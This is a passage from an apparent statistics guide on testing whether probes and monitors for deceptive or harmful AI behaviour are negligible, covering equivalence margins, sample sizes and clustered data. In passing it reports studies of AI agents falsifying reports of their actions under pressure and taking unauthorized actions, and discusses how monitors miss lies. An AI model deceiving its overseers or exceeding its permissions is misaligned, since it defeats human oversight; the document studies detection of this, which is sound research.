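An existing monitor can also set the standard. *Setting clinical performance specifications to develop and evaluate biomarkers for clinical use*, by Lord, St John and colleagues, recommends using the current test as the benchmark when a new one is meant to replace it. If a keyword filter already catches 15% of harmful requests at an acceptable false-alarm rate, a probe that catches 8% at the same rate should not replace it, even if the probe performs far better than chance. The probe could still be useful alongside the filter if it catches requests that the filter misses. For triage tests, which rule out disease so that fewer people need further tests, the paper instead bases the standard on an acceptable risk of missing a case. A probe that decides which conversations a more compute-intensive monitor will read is a triage test. It can flag half of all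 harmless conversations and still be worth running if it misses almost no harmful ones.

A theory may predict how strong a signal should be. If a feature labelled "deception" represents deception, it should be active in most lies, so a team could reasonably call the label wrong if the feature is active in fewer than half of them. But a feature active in 30% of lies and 1% of honest answers would fail that test and still make a good alarm for lies.

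Taking the prediction from an earlier result also causes problems. *Accepting the Null* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes a Bayesian test that compares "no effect" with the effect a reader would expect after seeing the original study. In one pair of psychology studies, the original found a standardised difference of 2.14 with 99 participants, and the replication found 0.26 with 14. Because the original effect was so large, the test treated any difference below about 0.8 as support for no effect, and the replication's result as strong support. Yet the replication's confidence interval reached 1.14, which for a probe would mean an AUROC of 0.79.

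Simonsohn prefers to set the threshold by what the earlier study could have detected, an approach that *Small telescopes* (2015) introduced for judging replications. Suppose a study of 50 people finds that they can feel the future. A replication with 125 people finds almost nothing, but its interval still includes a difference of 0.2. The original study had less than an 18% chance of detecting a difference that small, so its data were not good evidence for one. Simonsohn therefore accepts that the effect is either zero or too small for existing studies to detect.

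In a comparison of 100 replications, Simonsohn set the threshold for a negligible effect at the size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a probe study with 20 lies and 20 honest answers, that is an AUROC of about 0.64. With 600 of each, it is about 0.525. The smaller the original study, the larger the effect that counts as negligible. This makes sense when the question is whether an earlier paper had good evidence, but the usefulness of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on how large an earlier study of it was. The same objection applies to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026), which compares whole distributions and sets the margin at the smallest difference its test would detect with a chosen probability.

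The remaining option is to set the threshold by convention. Some researchers ignore correlations below 0.1 because, as *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, variables in large datasets often correlate weakly for reasons of no theoretical interest. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56. Treating an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 as negligible is a similar convention based on round numbers. Nobody can adjust a convention to fit the data, but a team can't tell from it how many harmful conversations they would miss.

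For a safety monitor, the margin should come from the decision it will inform or from the performance of the monitor already in use, because only these connect the margin to consequences. To test a theory, the margin should come from the theory's prediction, and to test an earlier paper's evidence, it should come from the size of effect that paper could have detected. A team that uses a conventional margin instead should say so.

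### Why an AUROC margin can mislead

Liu and Gandy point out that changing the measure of difference changes the hypothesis. For internal signals, the choice of measure can matter more than the width of the margin.

Take a feature that fires on 5% of lies and never on honest answers. A lie outscores an honest answer 5% of the time and ties with it otherwise, so the AUROC is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

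On 600 lies and 600 honest answers, the 90% interval would run from about 0.518 to 0.532. The feature passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55 easily, and a paper could correctly report its AUROC as negligible by that standard. Yet if a model told 60 lies, and the feature had an independent 5% chance of firing on each, the chance of at least one alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

An alarm like this could expose a model that lies habitually, though it is no use for stopping a particular lie. Its success depends largely on two assumptions. The lies have to be independent, because a feature that fires only on lies about money will never catch a model that lies only about its test results. The false-alarm rate also has to be very close to zero. If the feature doesn't fire on any of 600 honest answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 50 false alarms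 in every 10,000 honest answers.

The AUROC barely reflects the value of this feature because it gives little weight to low false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that a signal wrongly flags at a given threshold, and the detection rate is the share of lies it catches. The AUROC is the average detection rate as the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 100%. A monitor that may flag at most 1% of honest answers operates in the first hundredth of that range, which can add no more than 0.01 to the AUROC.

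Errors in the other direction are just as possible. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from an apparent authority. An automatic judge compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. The researchers then ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts, reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without.

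At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 7 of the 37 falsified runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. Most falsified runs evidently score just below a few honest ones, which barely affects the AUROC but makes the probe miss most of them at a strict threshold. A signal that caught no falsified runs below a 2% false-alarm rate and all of them above it would have an AUROC of 0.98.

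These detection rates are rough. With 7 successes in 37, the 95% interval is about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also counted detections per run but false alarms per neutral turn, and a run averages 16 turns, so the share of honest runs flagged may be above 1%. But if the AUROC ranks whole runs, as the counts suggest, its value of 0.979 means that share must be below about 2.6%.

The table compares these two signals with signals whose scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. It also includes an invented signal that gives very high scores to half of all lies and very low scores to the other half.

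| Signal | AUROC | Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, equal spread | 0.525 | 1.3% |
| Fires on 5% of lies, never on honest answers | 0.525 | at least 5% |
| Half of lies score very high, half very low | 0.50 | 50% |
| Normal scores, equal spread | 0.979 | 71% |
| AgentDecept falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% (false alarms per turn) |

Scores that split like the third signal's may be rare, but a narrow margin around an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out useful signals even when a higher score always means a higher chance of a lie. In that case, the largest share of lies a signal can detect at false-alarm rate f is 2 × AUROC − 1 + f. For an AUROC of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is 11%.

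### A margin from a review budget

A team that plans to use a signal as an alarm can avoid the problem by setting the margin on the detection rate itself. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations a day, and users seek help with a cyberattack in about 100 of them.

1. **Review budget.** Reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day.
2. **Minimum detection rate.** When the same reviewers read conversations that users have reported, one in 100 turns out to be harmful. To be worth their time, the signal has to do at least as well, which means 10 harmful conversations in 1,000. Since there are 100 harmful conversations a day, it must catch 10% of them.
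3. **False-alarm limit.** If 10 of the 1,000 flagged conversations are harmful, the other 990 are false alarms. They come from 99,900 harmless conversations, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 990/99,900, or about 1%.
4. **Margin.** The smallest effect of interest is a detection rate of 10% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A random score would catch 1%.

To claim that the signal is negligible for this purpose, the team has to reject the hypothesis that it catches 10% or more of harmful conversations. The team could set the threshold on harmless conversations and then score 200 harmful ones. If the signal flags 8 of them, the estimated detection rate is 4% and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 7%, which excludes 10%. The team also has to rule out a reversed signal with a second test on the lowest-scoring 1%, as in TOST.

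The rare-firing feature shows a gap in this rule. In this company it would flag five conversations a day, all of them harmful. It falls short of the 10% minimum, but it takes up only five of the 1,000 places in the review queue, and most teams would be glad to have it. A team that would accept such an alarm needs a second minimum for signals that flag few conversations. One possibility is 3% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which means three harmful conversations among about 103 flagged. A signal would then be negligible only if it fell short of both minimums.

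The least certain input is usually the number of harmful conversations. If there are 10 a day instead of 100, finding 10 in 1,000 reviews requires catching every one, so the minimum detection rate rises from 10% to 100%. Almost any signal would then be negligible for this job, even though the signal had not changed. This is why Normolle and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions about prevalence, and why a margin borrowed from another company's deployment may be useless.

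The result can be translated back into an AUROC if the scores are normal with equal spread. The required separation is

d = Φ⁻¹(0.10) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −1.28 + 2.33 ≈ 1.04

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and this gives an AUROC of Φ(1.04/√2) ≈ 0.77. The familiar margin of 0.55 is therefore far too strict for this job if the scores are normal. It is also slightly too lax in the worst well-behaved case, where a signal with an AUROC of 0.55 could catch 11%. The team should test the detection rate directly and keep the conclusion equally specific. A signal with an AUROC of 0.70 may be too weak to run as an alarm on its own, but it would be wrong to say that it does not track the property.

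### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Many published null results come with no margin, so anyone interpreting them has to choose one after the fact. Campbell and Gustafson describe what they call a pathological case, in which a researcher looks at the 90% interval, say −0.2 to 0.5, and sets the margin just outside it, at ±0.51. The equivalence test then succeeds, as it would with any data. This method would make the probe with an AUROC of 0.56 on 20 examples per class "equivalent to chance" within a margin of 0.28 to 0.72.

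They also discuss an objection by the statistician Ng, who considered a researcher testing a long list of margins and reporting the narrowest one that passes. The error rate stays under control because the hypotheses are nested. But as the list grows, the chance that a second study of the same size would confirm the result falls towards one half. This happens because the reported margin approaches the edge of the first study's interval, and the second study's interval is as likely to end beyond that edge as short of it.

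Campbell and Gustafson argue that a margin is valid if it doesn't depend on the data. Fixing it in advance guarantees this, but a margin chosen later can also be independent of the data. The maker of an inhaled insulin failed to show that its drug was superior and had set no margin for showing that it was no worse. The US drug regulator still accepted that it was no worse, because insulin trials have a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points of blood-sugar control and the interval ended at 0.3. Two trials of a blood thinner met a margin fixed beforehand, but an advisory committee judged that margin too generous. Since researchers gain from a wide margin, Campbell and Gustafson prefer that an independent party set it. For a probe, this could be the team that runs the review queue.

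Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reject the premise that a margin has to come first. They propose reporting the bound that the data support, Δ̂, chosen so that the true effect μ lies below it with 95% probability over repeated studies:

Pr(μ < Δ̂) ≥ 0.95

Koobs and Koning argue for this number by showing how a decision maker can use it. Suppose that, for every possible decision, the loss never falls as the true effect grows. A regulator setting a limit on a food with a harmful ingredient is in this position, because more of the ingredient means more harm whatever the limit is. Koobs and Koning prove that, with at least 95% probability, the actual loss is no greater than it would be if the effect were exactly Δ̂. This is because the actual loss can be greater only if the true effect is at or above the bound, which happens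 at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the regulator chooses the limit after seeing the data.

In the monitoring example, the upper limit of 7% means that switching the signal off would lose at most 7 catches a day. Reporting only "below 10%" would show just that the loss is under 10. An upper limit on the effect does not limit the loss from keeping the signal on, however, because a monitor that takes up reviewers' time does more harm the weaker it is.

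Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on which side of the margin the effect lies. They think such cases are rare, because researchers would otherwise find margins easier to choose. One objection is that a data-dependent margin passes its own test by construction. Koobs and Koning reply that nobody needs to run that test, and the bound can be useful without it.

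Calculating bounds at several confidence levels and picking the most attractive one invalidates their statistical guarantee. Researchers can avoid this problem by building bounds from e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. They can then choose the confidence level after seeing the data, with a guarantee that holds on average over the choice. They can also combine evidence from independent studies by multiplying the e-values. Bounds built this way are usually wider than standard bounds at any single level.

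The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Campbell and Gustafson themselves recommend reporting the confidence interval when no margin exists, and the bound is one end of that interval. They object only to presenting it as a successful test. A team that must either keep a monitor or switch it off has a break-even point, even if its losses change smoothly, and it can calculate that point from its costs without looking at the results. Calling a signal negligible requires both a bound from the data and a margin from the costs.

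### Exclusion bounds

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) follows this division in its wording. The study examined what happens when a research pipeline replaces the language model that scores its proposals with a newer version. Zhang and Yang tested whether giving both versions the same facts about a proposal would bring their scores closer together. On 128 proposals, the facts reduced the gap by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158). The smallest margin at which this result would pass TOST was ±0.143.

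Zhang and Yang call this number an *exclusion bound*, meaning that the data rule out effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more at the 5% level. They do not claim that the two conditions are equivalent, because they took the bound from the data and not from a smallest effect of interest. Beside each bound they print the effect that the design had an 80% chance of detecting, here 0.142, to show what the experiment could have found.

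Another of their experiments shows how a bound lets researchers say which effect sizes they have ruled out. They tested whether revising a proposal with a particular judge's feedback improves it more than generic revision does, as scored by other judges. On 20 proposals, the difference was 0.062 standard deviations and the bound was 0.262. They conclude that the data exclude gains of 0.26 or more and that effects between 0.10 and 0.25 remain possible. A reader who cares about a gain of 0.2 can therefore see that the experiment doesn't settle the question.

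A paper can call a result null when it is only inconclusive. Zhang and Yang repeated an experiment on 33 proposals with a pair of Mistral models, found an effect of −0.082, and could exclude only effects beyond ±0.427. They write in their main text that the replication "returned null", but they say in their appendix that this bound exceeds any defensible smallest effect of interest and that readers should treat the result as inconclusive rather than null.

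For the probe tested on 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the 90% interval for AUROC extends as far as 0.21 from chance, so it is accurate to report that the data exclude an AUROC above 0.71 or below 0.29. With 600 examples per class and a measured AUROC of 0.51, the data exclude values above 0.537 or below 0.463.

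## How many labelled examples does a negative claim need?

The two tests of the deception probe gave similar estimates, 0.56 and 0.51, but only the test with 600 examples per class could support a negative claim. Before labelling any examples, a team can calculate how many it needs for its margin.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose a signal is useless, so that its scores follow the same distribution on lies and on honest answers. The Hanley–McNeil formula then becomes very simple. With an AUROC of 0.5, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3, and for n lies and n honest answers

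SE² = (2n + 1)/(12n²) ≈ 1/(6n)

Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, assume normally distributed scores instead, and multiply the variance by π/3 because an AUROC uses only the ranking of the scores. For an AUROC of 0.5 and classes of equal size, their formula also gives a variance of 1/(6n).

TOST with a margin of 0.5 ± δ passes when the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside each end:

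|estimate − 0.5| ≤ δ − 1.645 × SE

If the true AUROC is 0.5, the estimate lands within 1.282 standard errors of it 80% of the time. For 80% power, the right-hand side must therefore be at least 1.282 × SE, which means δ ≥ 2.926 × SE. Substituting the standard error gives

n ≥ 2.926²/(6δ²) ≈ 8.56/(6δ²)

The 1.282 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time. An equivalence test on a useless signal can fail because the estimate is too high or too low, so the 20% of failures divide into 10% on each side. Lakens makes this adjustment in his formula. It is easy to use 0.842 by mistake, which is the 80% value used in power calculations for detecting an effect.

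Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that certifying two compressed versions of a model as equally accurate, to within 2 percentage points, takes 2,730 test questions for 80% power. This calculation leaves out the need to rule out a 2-point difference in both directions. With that included, 2,730 questions give only about 60% power, and 80% power takes about 3,780. The evaluation used 1,000 questions, which is too few by either figure.

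The table gives the number of examples needed in each class.

| Margin | Fewest with which the test can pass | 80% power, true AUROC 0.50 | 90% power, true AUROC 0.50 | 80% power, true AUROC 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 46 | 143 | 181 | 169 |
| ±0.05 | 181 | 571 | 722 | 1,145 |
| ±0.03 | 502 | 1,586 | 2,005 | 10,305 |
| ±0.02 | 1,128 | 3,569 | 4,510 | impossible |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The last column matters because a true AUROC of exactly 0.5 is an optimistic assumption, given that activations nearly always carry a little information about the property. If the true value is 0.52, a margin of ±0.05 leaves only 0.03 between the truth and the nearer end. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses that distance in place of the full margin. Nearly all failures now come from estimates that are too high, so the calculation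 goes back to 0.842:

n ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)²/(6 × 0.03²) ≈ 1,145

A team that planned for a true AUROC of 0.50, with a margin of ±0.05, and collected 571 examples per class would have only a 54% chance of passing the test if the true AUROC were 0.52. With a margin of ±0.02, a true AUROC of 0.52 is exactly at the edge of the margin, so the chance of passing is at most 5% however many examples the team collects.

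The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and that both classes have the same distribution of scores. A signal that gives very high scores to half of all lies and very low scores to the other half also has an AUROC of 0.5, but its variance is 1/(4n), the largest possible. This raises the requirement for ±0.05 from 571 to 857 examples per class. Ties reduce the variance. A feature that is zero on nearly every text has a much smaller variance, which is why the feature that fired on 5% of lies could pass so easily with 600 examples per class.

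### Studies that cannot succeed

The study with 20 lies and 20 honest answers could not have passed the equivalence test, even with the margin widened to ±0.10, because an estimate of exactly 0.5 would not have ruled out an AUROC of 0.65. A team can work this out before it runs the model.

*Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* (Campbell, 2022) found the same in simulated regressions. With 180 observations and two explanatory variables, the power was "strictly zero" for any margin below 0.115 on the standardised coefficient. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) uses the term "negligibility floor" for the general condition that an interval wider than the margin can't fit inside it.

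At 181 examples per class, just above the minimum, the 90% interval is barely narrower than a margin of ±0.05, so the test passes only if the estimate is almost exactly 0.5. The test's power rises to 37% at 300 examples per class and 82% at 600.

A different statistical method would not rescue the small study. Hait derives a limit that applies to every procedure, Bayesian ones included. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is either 0.525, inside the margin, or 0.575, outside it. With 20 normally distributed scores per class, the chance of mistaking the first for the second and the chance of the reverse error add up to at least about 0.78. Tossing a coin gives a total of 1. With 571 per class the minimum falls to about 0.13. (Hait proves the limit for large samples, so the figure for 20 per class is approximate.)

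### Detecting an effect and excluding one

An ordinary significance test needs about 524 examples per class for an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.55, and the equivalence test needs 571. Negative claims therefore don't require much more data than positive claims about effects of the same size. They seem to need far more because most probe papers look for large effects. A study can show that an AUROC of 0.90 is better than chance with very few examples, but it would need more to rule out an AUROC of 0.60 when making a negative claim.

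The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a significance test would detect with a given power. With 20 examples per class, the test has 80% power only if the true AUROC is about 0.75 or higher. Reporting this number helps readers judge the design, but a non-significant result does not show that the AUROC is below 0.75. The test would miss a true AUROC of 0.75 a fifth of the time, and the minimum detectable effect is calculated without the observed results. For example, an estimate of 0.66 would not be significant at this sample size (p ≈ 0.06), yet its 90% interval would reach 0.80. After the experiment, the upper limit on the effect should come from the interval or the exclusion bound taken from it.

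A study with good power for both tests can still be inconclusive. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* warns that this may happen when a study is planned around the smallest effect that matters. With 571 examples per class, a margin of ±0.05 and a true AUROC of exactly 0.55, a team has about an 83% chance of finding that the signal is better than chance. But it has only a 5% chance of wrongly calling the signal negligible and a 2.5% chance of placing it above the margin, so more than nine times in ten the three-sided procedure will not settle whether the signal matters. The true AUROC has to be about 0.60 before the same study has an 80% chance of showing that the signal matters.

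### The rarer class sets the limit

Honest answers are usually easy to collect, and verified lies are not. With n₁ lies and n₀ honest answers, the variance near chance is approximately

SE² ≈ (1/12) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

If honest answers are unlimited, the second term disappears and leaves 1/(12n₁). The 90% interval can then fit inside a margin of ±0.05 only if 1.645/√(12n₁) is less than 0.05, which requires at least 91 lies. A team with fewer lies cannot make the claim, however many honest answers it has. Reaching 80% power requires at least 286 lies.

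Shieh also gives a formula for planning one group when the size of the other is fixed. For the same margin and 80% power, it produces these combinations:

| Lies | Honest answers needed |
|---|---|
| 571 | 571 |
| 400 | 997 |
| 300 | 5,891 |
| 286 | about 150,000 |

If lies are hard to find, it is worth collecting two or three honest answers for each lie, but further honest answers quickly become less useful. The AgentDecept study had 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. If its probe had scored exactly 0.5 on them, the 90% interval would have been 0.5 ± 0.083. Adding a million honest runs would have narrowed it only to ± 0.078, while doubling the falsified runs to 74 would have narrowed it to ± 0.062.

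A paper that reports "10,000 test examples" may provide little evidence for a negative claim if one class has few examples. Readers need the count for each class, because the smaller count largely determines how precise a near-chance result is.

### What zero detections can show

Some negative claims rest on a count of zero: the feature labelled "deception" did not fire in any of the lies. If the feature fires in a share p of all lies, it stays silent through n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

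p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of side effects in small drug trials where no patient has had one. The same calculation applies to a feature that never fired on a set of labelled lies. If the set contained 10 lies, the feature may still fire on up to 26% of lies in general, and if it contained 30, on up to 9.5%. For more than about 30 examples, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of examples.

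*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and also considers what happens when researchers watch for many possible events at once. Interpretability researchers do this whenever they check a list of features. If none of 100 features activates on any of 30 lies, a simple correction for 100 comparisons raises the upper limit on each feature's activation rate on lies from 9.5% to 22%.

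The formula also gives the number of examples needed for a chosen limit. To claim that a feature fires in fewer than 5% of lies, a team needs 59 lies without a single firing, and for fewer than 1% it needs 299. But a feature whose true rate is below the limit can still fire during the test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of never occurring in 299 trials. A test that allows no firings therefore has good power only if the true rate is far below the limit.

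A design that allows a few firings is less strict. In the earlier monitoring example, the team wanted to rule out a detection rate of 10% or more at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 46 harmful conversations, it can do so if the signal flags no more than one. A useless signal, which flags 1%, will meet that condition 92% of the time. If the signal really catches 5%, the team needs about 200 harmful conversations for 80% power. Both numbers are well below the 571 needed for an AUROC margin of ±0.05, because ruling out a tenfold improvement over chance is easier. The team still needs thousands of harmless conversations to set the threshold, since 1,000 would leave only about ten above it.

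Whether a count of zero is meaningful also depends on how researchers measured the signal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, a researcher who reads a feature only at the last token of each reply may miss times when it fired earlier in the text.

### Clean safety tests and rare harms

Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output either on 0.1% of test prompts or on half as many, 0.05%. A widely used set of prompts, AdvBench, has 520. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing no harm at the higher rate, divided by the same probability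 at the lower rate:

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets Kaur examined contains.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate. Zero harms in 520 prompts also puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the true rate. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful as long as developers report what they have ruled out. "No harmful outputs observed" is only weak evidence against harms that occur in one response in 10,000.

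Kaur also finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. At that rate, 520 prompts would produce about five harms on average, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

A likelihood ratio depends on how far apart the two hypotheses are, so the same result can be strong evidence against one claim and almost none against another. Suppose a feature fires on none of 10 lies, and an irrelevant feature would fire on 1% of texts. If the label "deception" implies that the feature fires on 90% of lies, this result lowers the odds of that claim by a factor of billions. If the claim is only that the feature fires on 5% of lies, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, so the odds fall by only about a third. Ten lies can therefore be enough to refute the label but too few to show that the feature is useless as an alarm,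 because it might still fire on a small share of lies.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each possible error would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and starts from even odds. The regulator then needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. All these figures apply to independent prompts, so rewordings of the same request count for less.

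### Planning by simulation

Sample-size formulas become unreliable when scores have many ties, the classes have different spreads, or the margin concerns a detection rate at a strict threshold. In those cases, a team can simulate the whole study instead. *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) is a tutorial on this for psychologists who study eyewitness memory, with code, an R package called ROCpower and a web app. It reports that only 65 of 239 eyewitness experiments using ROC curves included a power analysis, and only three of those 65 gave enough detail to reproduce it.

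For a probe, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Choose distributions of scores for lies and honest answers that give the true AUROC the team expects. Pilot data can suggest their shape.
2. Draw a dataset of the planned size from them, with the planned number of examples in each class.
3. Calculate the AUROC and its 90% interval by the method planned for the real data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The share of intervals that lie inside the margin is the power.

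In one of the tutorial's examples, people rate 200 items they have seen and 200 they have not, and the researchers treat an AUROC below 0.60 as negligible. The simulated power is 0.93 if the true AUROC is 0.50 and 0.80 if it is 0.53. The normal approximation gives 0.93 and 0.78, so simulation adds little in a simple case. It becomes worthwhile when a team needs to include complications from its own data, such as a feature that is zero on 95% of texts. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

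The team should also run the simulation with the true AUROC set at the edge of the margin, where the test should pass no more than about 5% of the time. If it passes more often, the interval is too narrow for that kind of data, and a high simulated power can't be relied on.

### Stopping early

Labelling lies is slow, so a team may prefer to label them in batches and stop once the answer is clear. It can't simply run TOST after every batch and stop at the first success, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the sample size is fixed beforehand. It recommends a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, which lets the team check the results as often as it likes.

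This freedom can be expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling a model's answers until such an interval lies entirely above or entirely below a chosen error rate. With the width that it uses, a feature would have to stay silent through 296 lies before the team could put its firing rate below 10%. A fixed plan that demands zero firings needs 29. (The fixed plan is already partly sequential, since the team can give up at the first firing without any correction.)

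A few planned looks require fewer examples. Suppose a team with a margin of ±0.05 looks at 400 and at 700 examples per class, and requires the 95% interval to fit inside the margin at either look. The chance of a false negative claim is then at most 2.5% per look, or 5% in total. If the true AUROC is 0.5, the team has a 38% chance of finishing at the first look and uses about 587 examples per class on average. The single test needed 571, so the early look saves nothing. A less crude correction would produce a small saving, but the saving cannot be large because no look can succeed until the interval is narrower than the margin.

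Simulated medical trials show the same difficulty. In *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement*, trials rarely stopped early for equivalence under a strict rule. Loosening the rule raised the rate of equivalence declarations from 21.3% to 30.3% when the treatments were truly equal, but also from 0.1% to 8.7% when they differed by one percentage point.

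Checking the results early helps more when the signal works. If a probe has a true AUROC of 0.65, the team can usually tell that it works long before labelling 400 examples per class, and can then drop its negative claim and skip the remaining labelling. Stopping for this reason needs no statistical correction, because dropping a negative claim can't produce a false one. To claim that the probe *does* track deception, the team must correct for the extra checks in that test as well.

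## What counts as an independent observation, and what does chance look like?

All these sample sizes assume independent examples, but researchers often sample fifty replies to each prompt, reword one scenario twenty times, or score every token of a reply. A test set built this way can have thousands of rows that come from only a handful of situations.

### What a repeated prompt adds

Replies to the same prompt share its topic, difficulty and any temptation to lie, so their scores tend to be similar. Paraphrases of a scenario share nearly as much. Tokens from one reply may share even more, because each token's activations depend on the text before it and the whole reply usually gets one label.

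Suppose each prompt supplies m scores with variance σ², and any two scores from the same prompt have correlation ρ. Their average has variance

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent scores would give σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With 8 prompts, 50 generations each and a correlation of 0.3,

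1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7  and  400/15.7 ≈ 25

An interval that treats the 400 generations as independent is therefore about four times too narrow. Sampling more replies per prompt hardly helps. Five replies per prompt already give an effective sample size of about 18, and with eight prompts it can never exceed 8/0.3 ≈ 27. Spreading the same 400 generations over 80 prompts would raise the effective sample size from 25 to about 182.

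Repeated examples can leave a test with too little independent data to support a negative claim. The earlier probe test with 600 lies and 600 honest answers passed with a margin of 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose, though, that each class contained ten rewordings of each of 60 scenarios, with different scenarios for the two classes, and that the correlation within a scenario is again 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so each class is equivalent to about 162 independent examples, and the 90% interval widens from 0.483–0.537 to roughly 0.457–0.563. The test now fails, and it could not have passed, because this margin needs at least 181 independent examples per class.

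Real studies can have far more repetition than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports one set of 5,200 judged generations from eight questions.

### Resampling whole scenarios

The design effect needs an estimate of ρ, and it doesn't fit every test set. If each scenario supplies both a lie and an honest answer, differences between scenarios partly cancel, and the ordinary interval can even be too wide. A *cluster bootstrap* deals with both cases:

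1. Draw scenarios at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains. Some will come up twice and some not at all.
2. Keep every example from each scenario drawn, and count the examples twice if the scenario came up twice.
3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form the 90% interval to compare with the margin.

Resampling single rows instead would repeat the original mistake of treating the rows as independent. The choice barely matters when there is little repetition. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) had 67 positive examples about 63 people, and its 95% interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without. Resampling by cluster needs a reasonable number of clusters. With only eight, a 90% bootstrap interval for a simple average is about a fifth too narrow.

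The right cluster depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained probes to predict when an AI agent was about to take an unauthorized action. Their tasks came from 24 templates in eight families, such as data deletion and access rights. When they tested probes on families left out of training, the average AUROC was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.82 from a bootstrap over scenarios. But the AUROC was 0.90 for data deletion and 0.64 for limits on cost and service. The interval applies to new scenarios from these eight families, and the AUROC for a ninth family could easily fall outside it.

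### A null result that depended on the unit

Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. One experiment tested whether editing the model's weights could remove a general disposition to misbehave without impairing the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf measured how much more the edit lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers than its preference for in-character ones. The same statistics apply to testing a detector.

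Before the run, Nadaf set an equivalence margin of ±0.4 standard deviations. The 95% interval, −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside that margin and supported the claim that any selective effect was negligible. But the interval treated 195 test items as independent when they came from only 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative answers. The 120 items about bad characters were likewise 24 items in five framings. When Nadaf grouped the items properly, the lower end of the interval fell outside the margin. A design effect of about 1.6 would have been enough to cause this.

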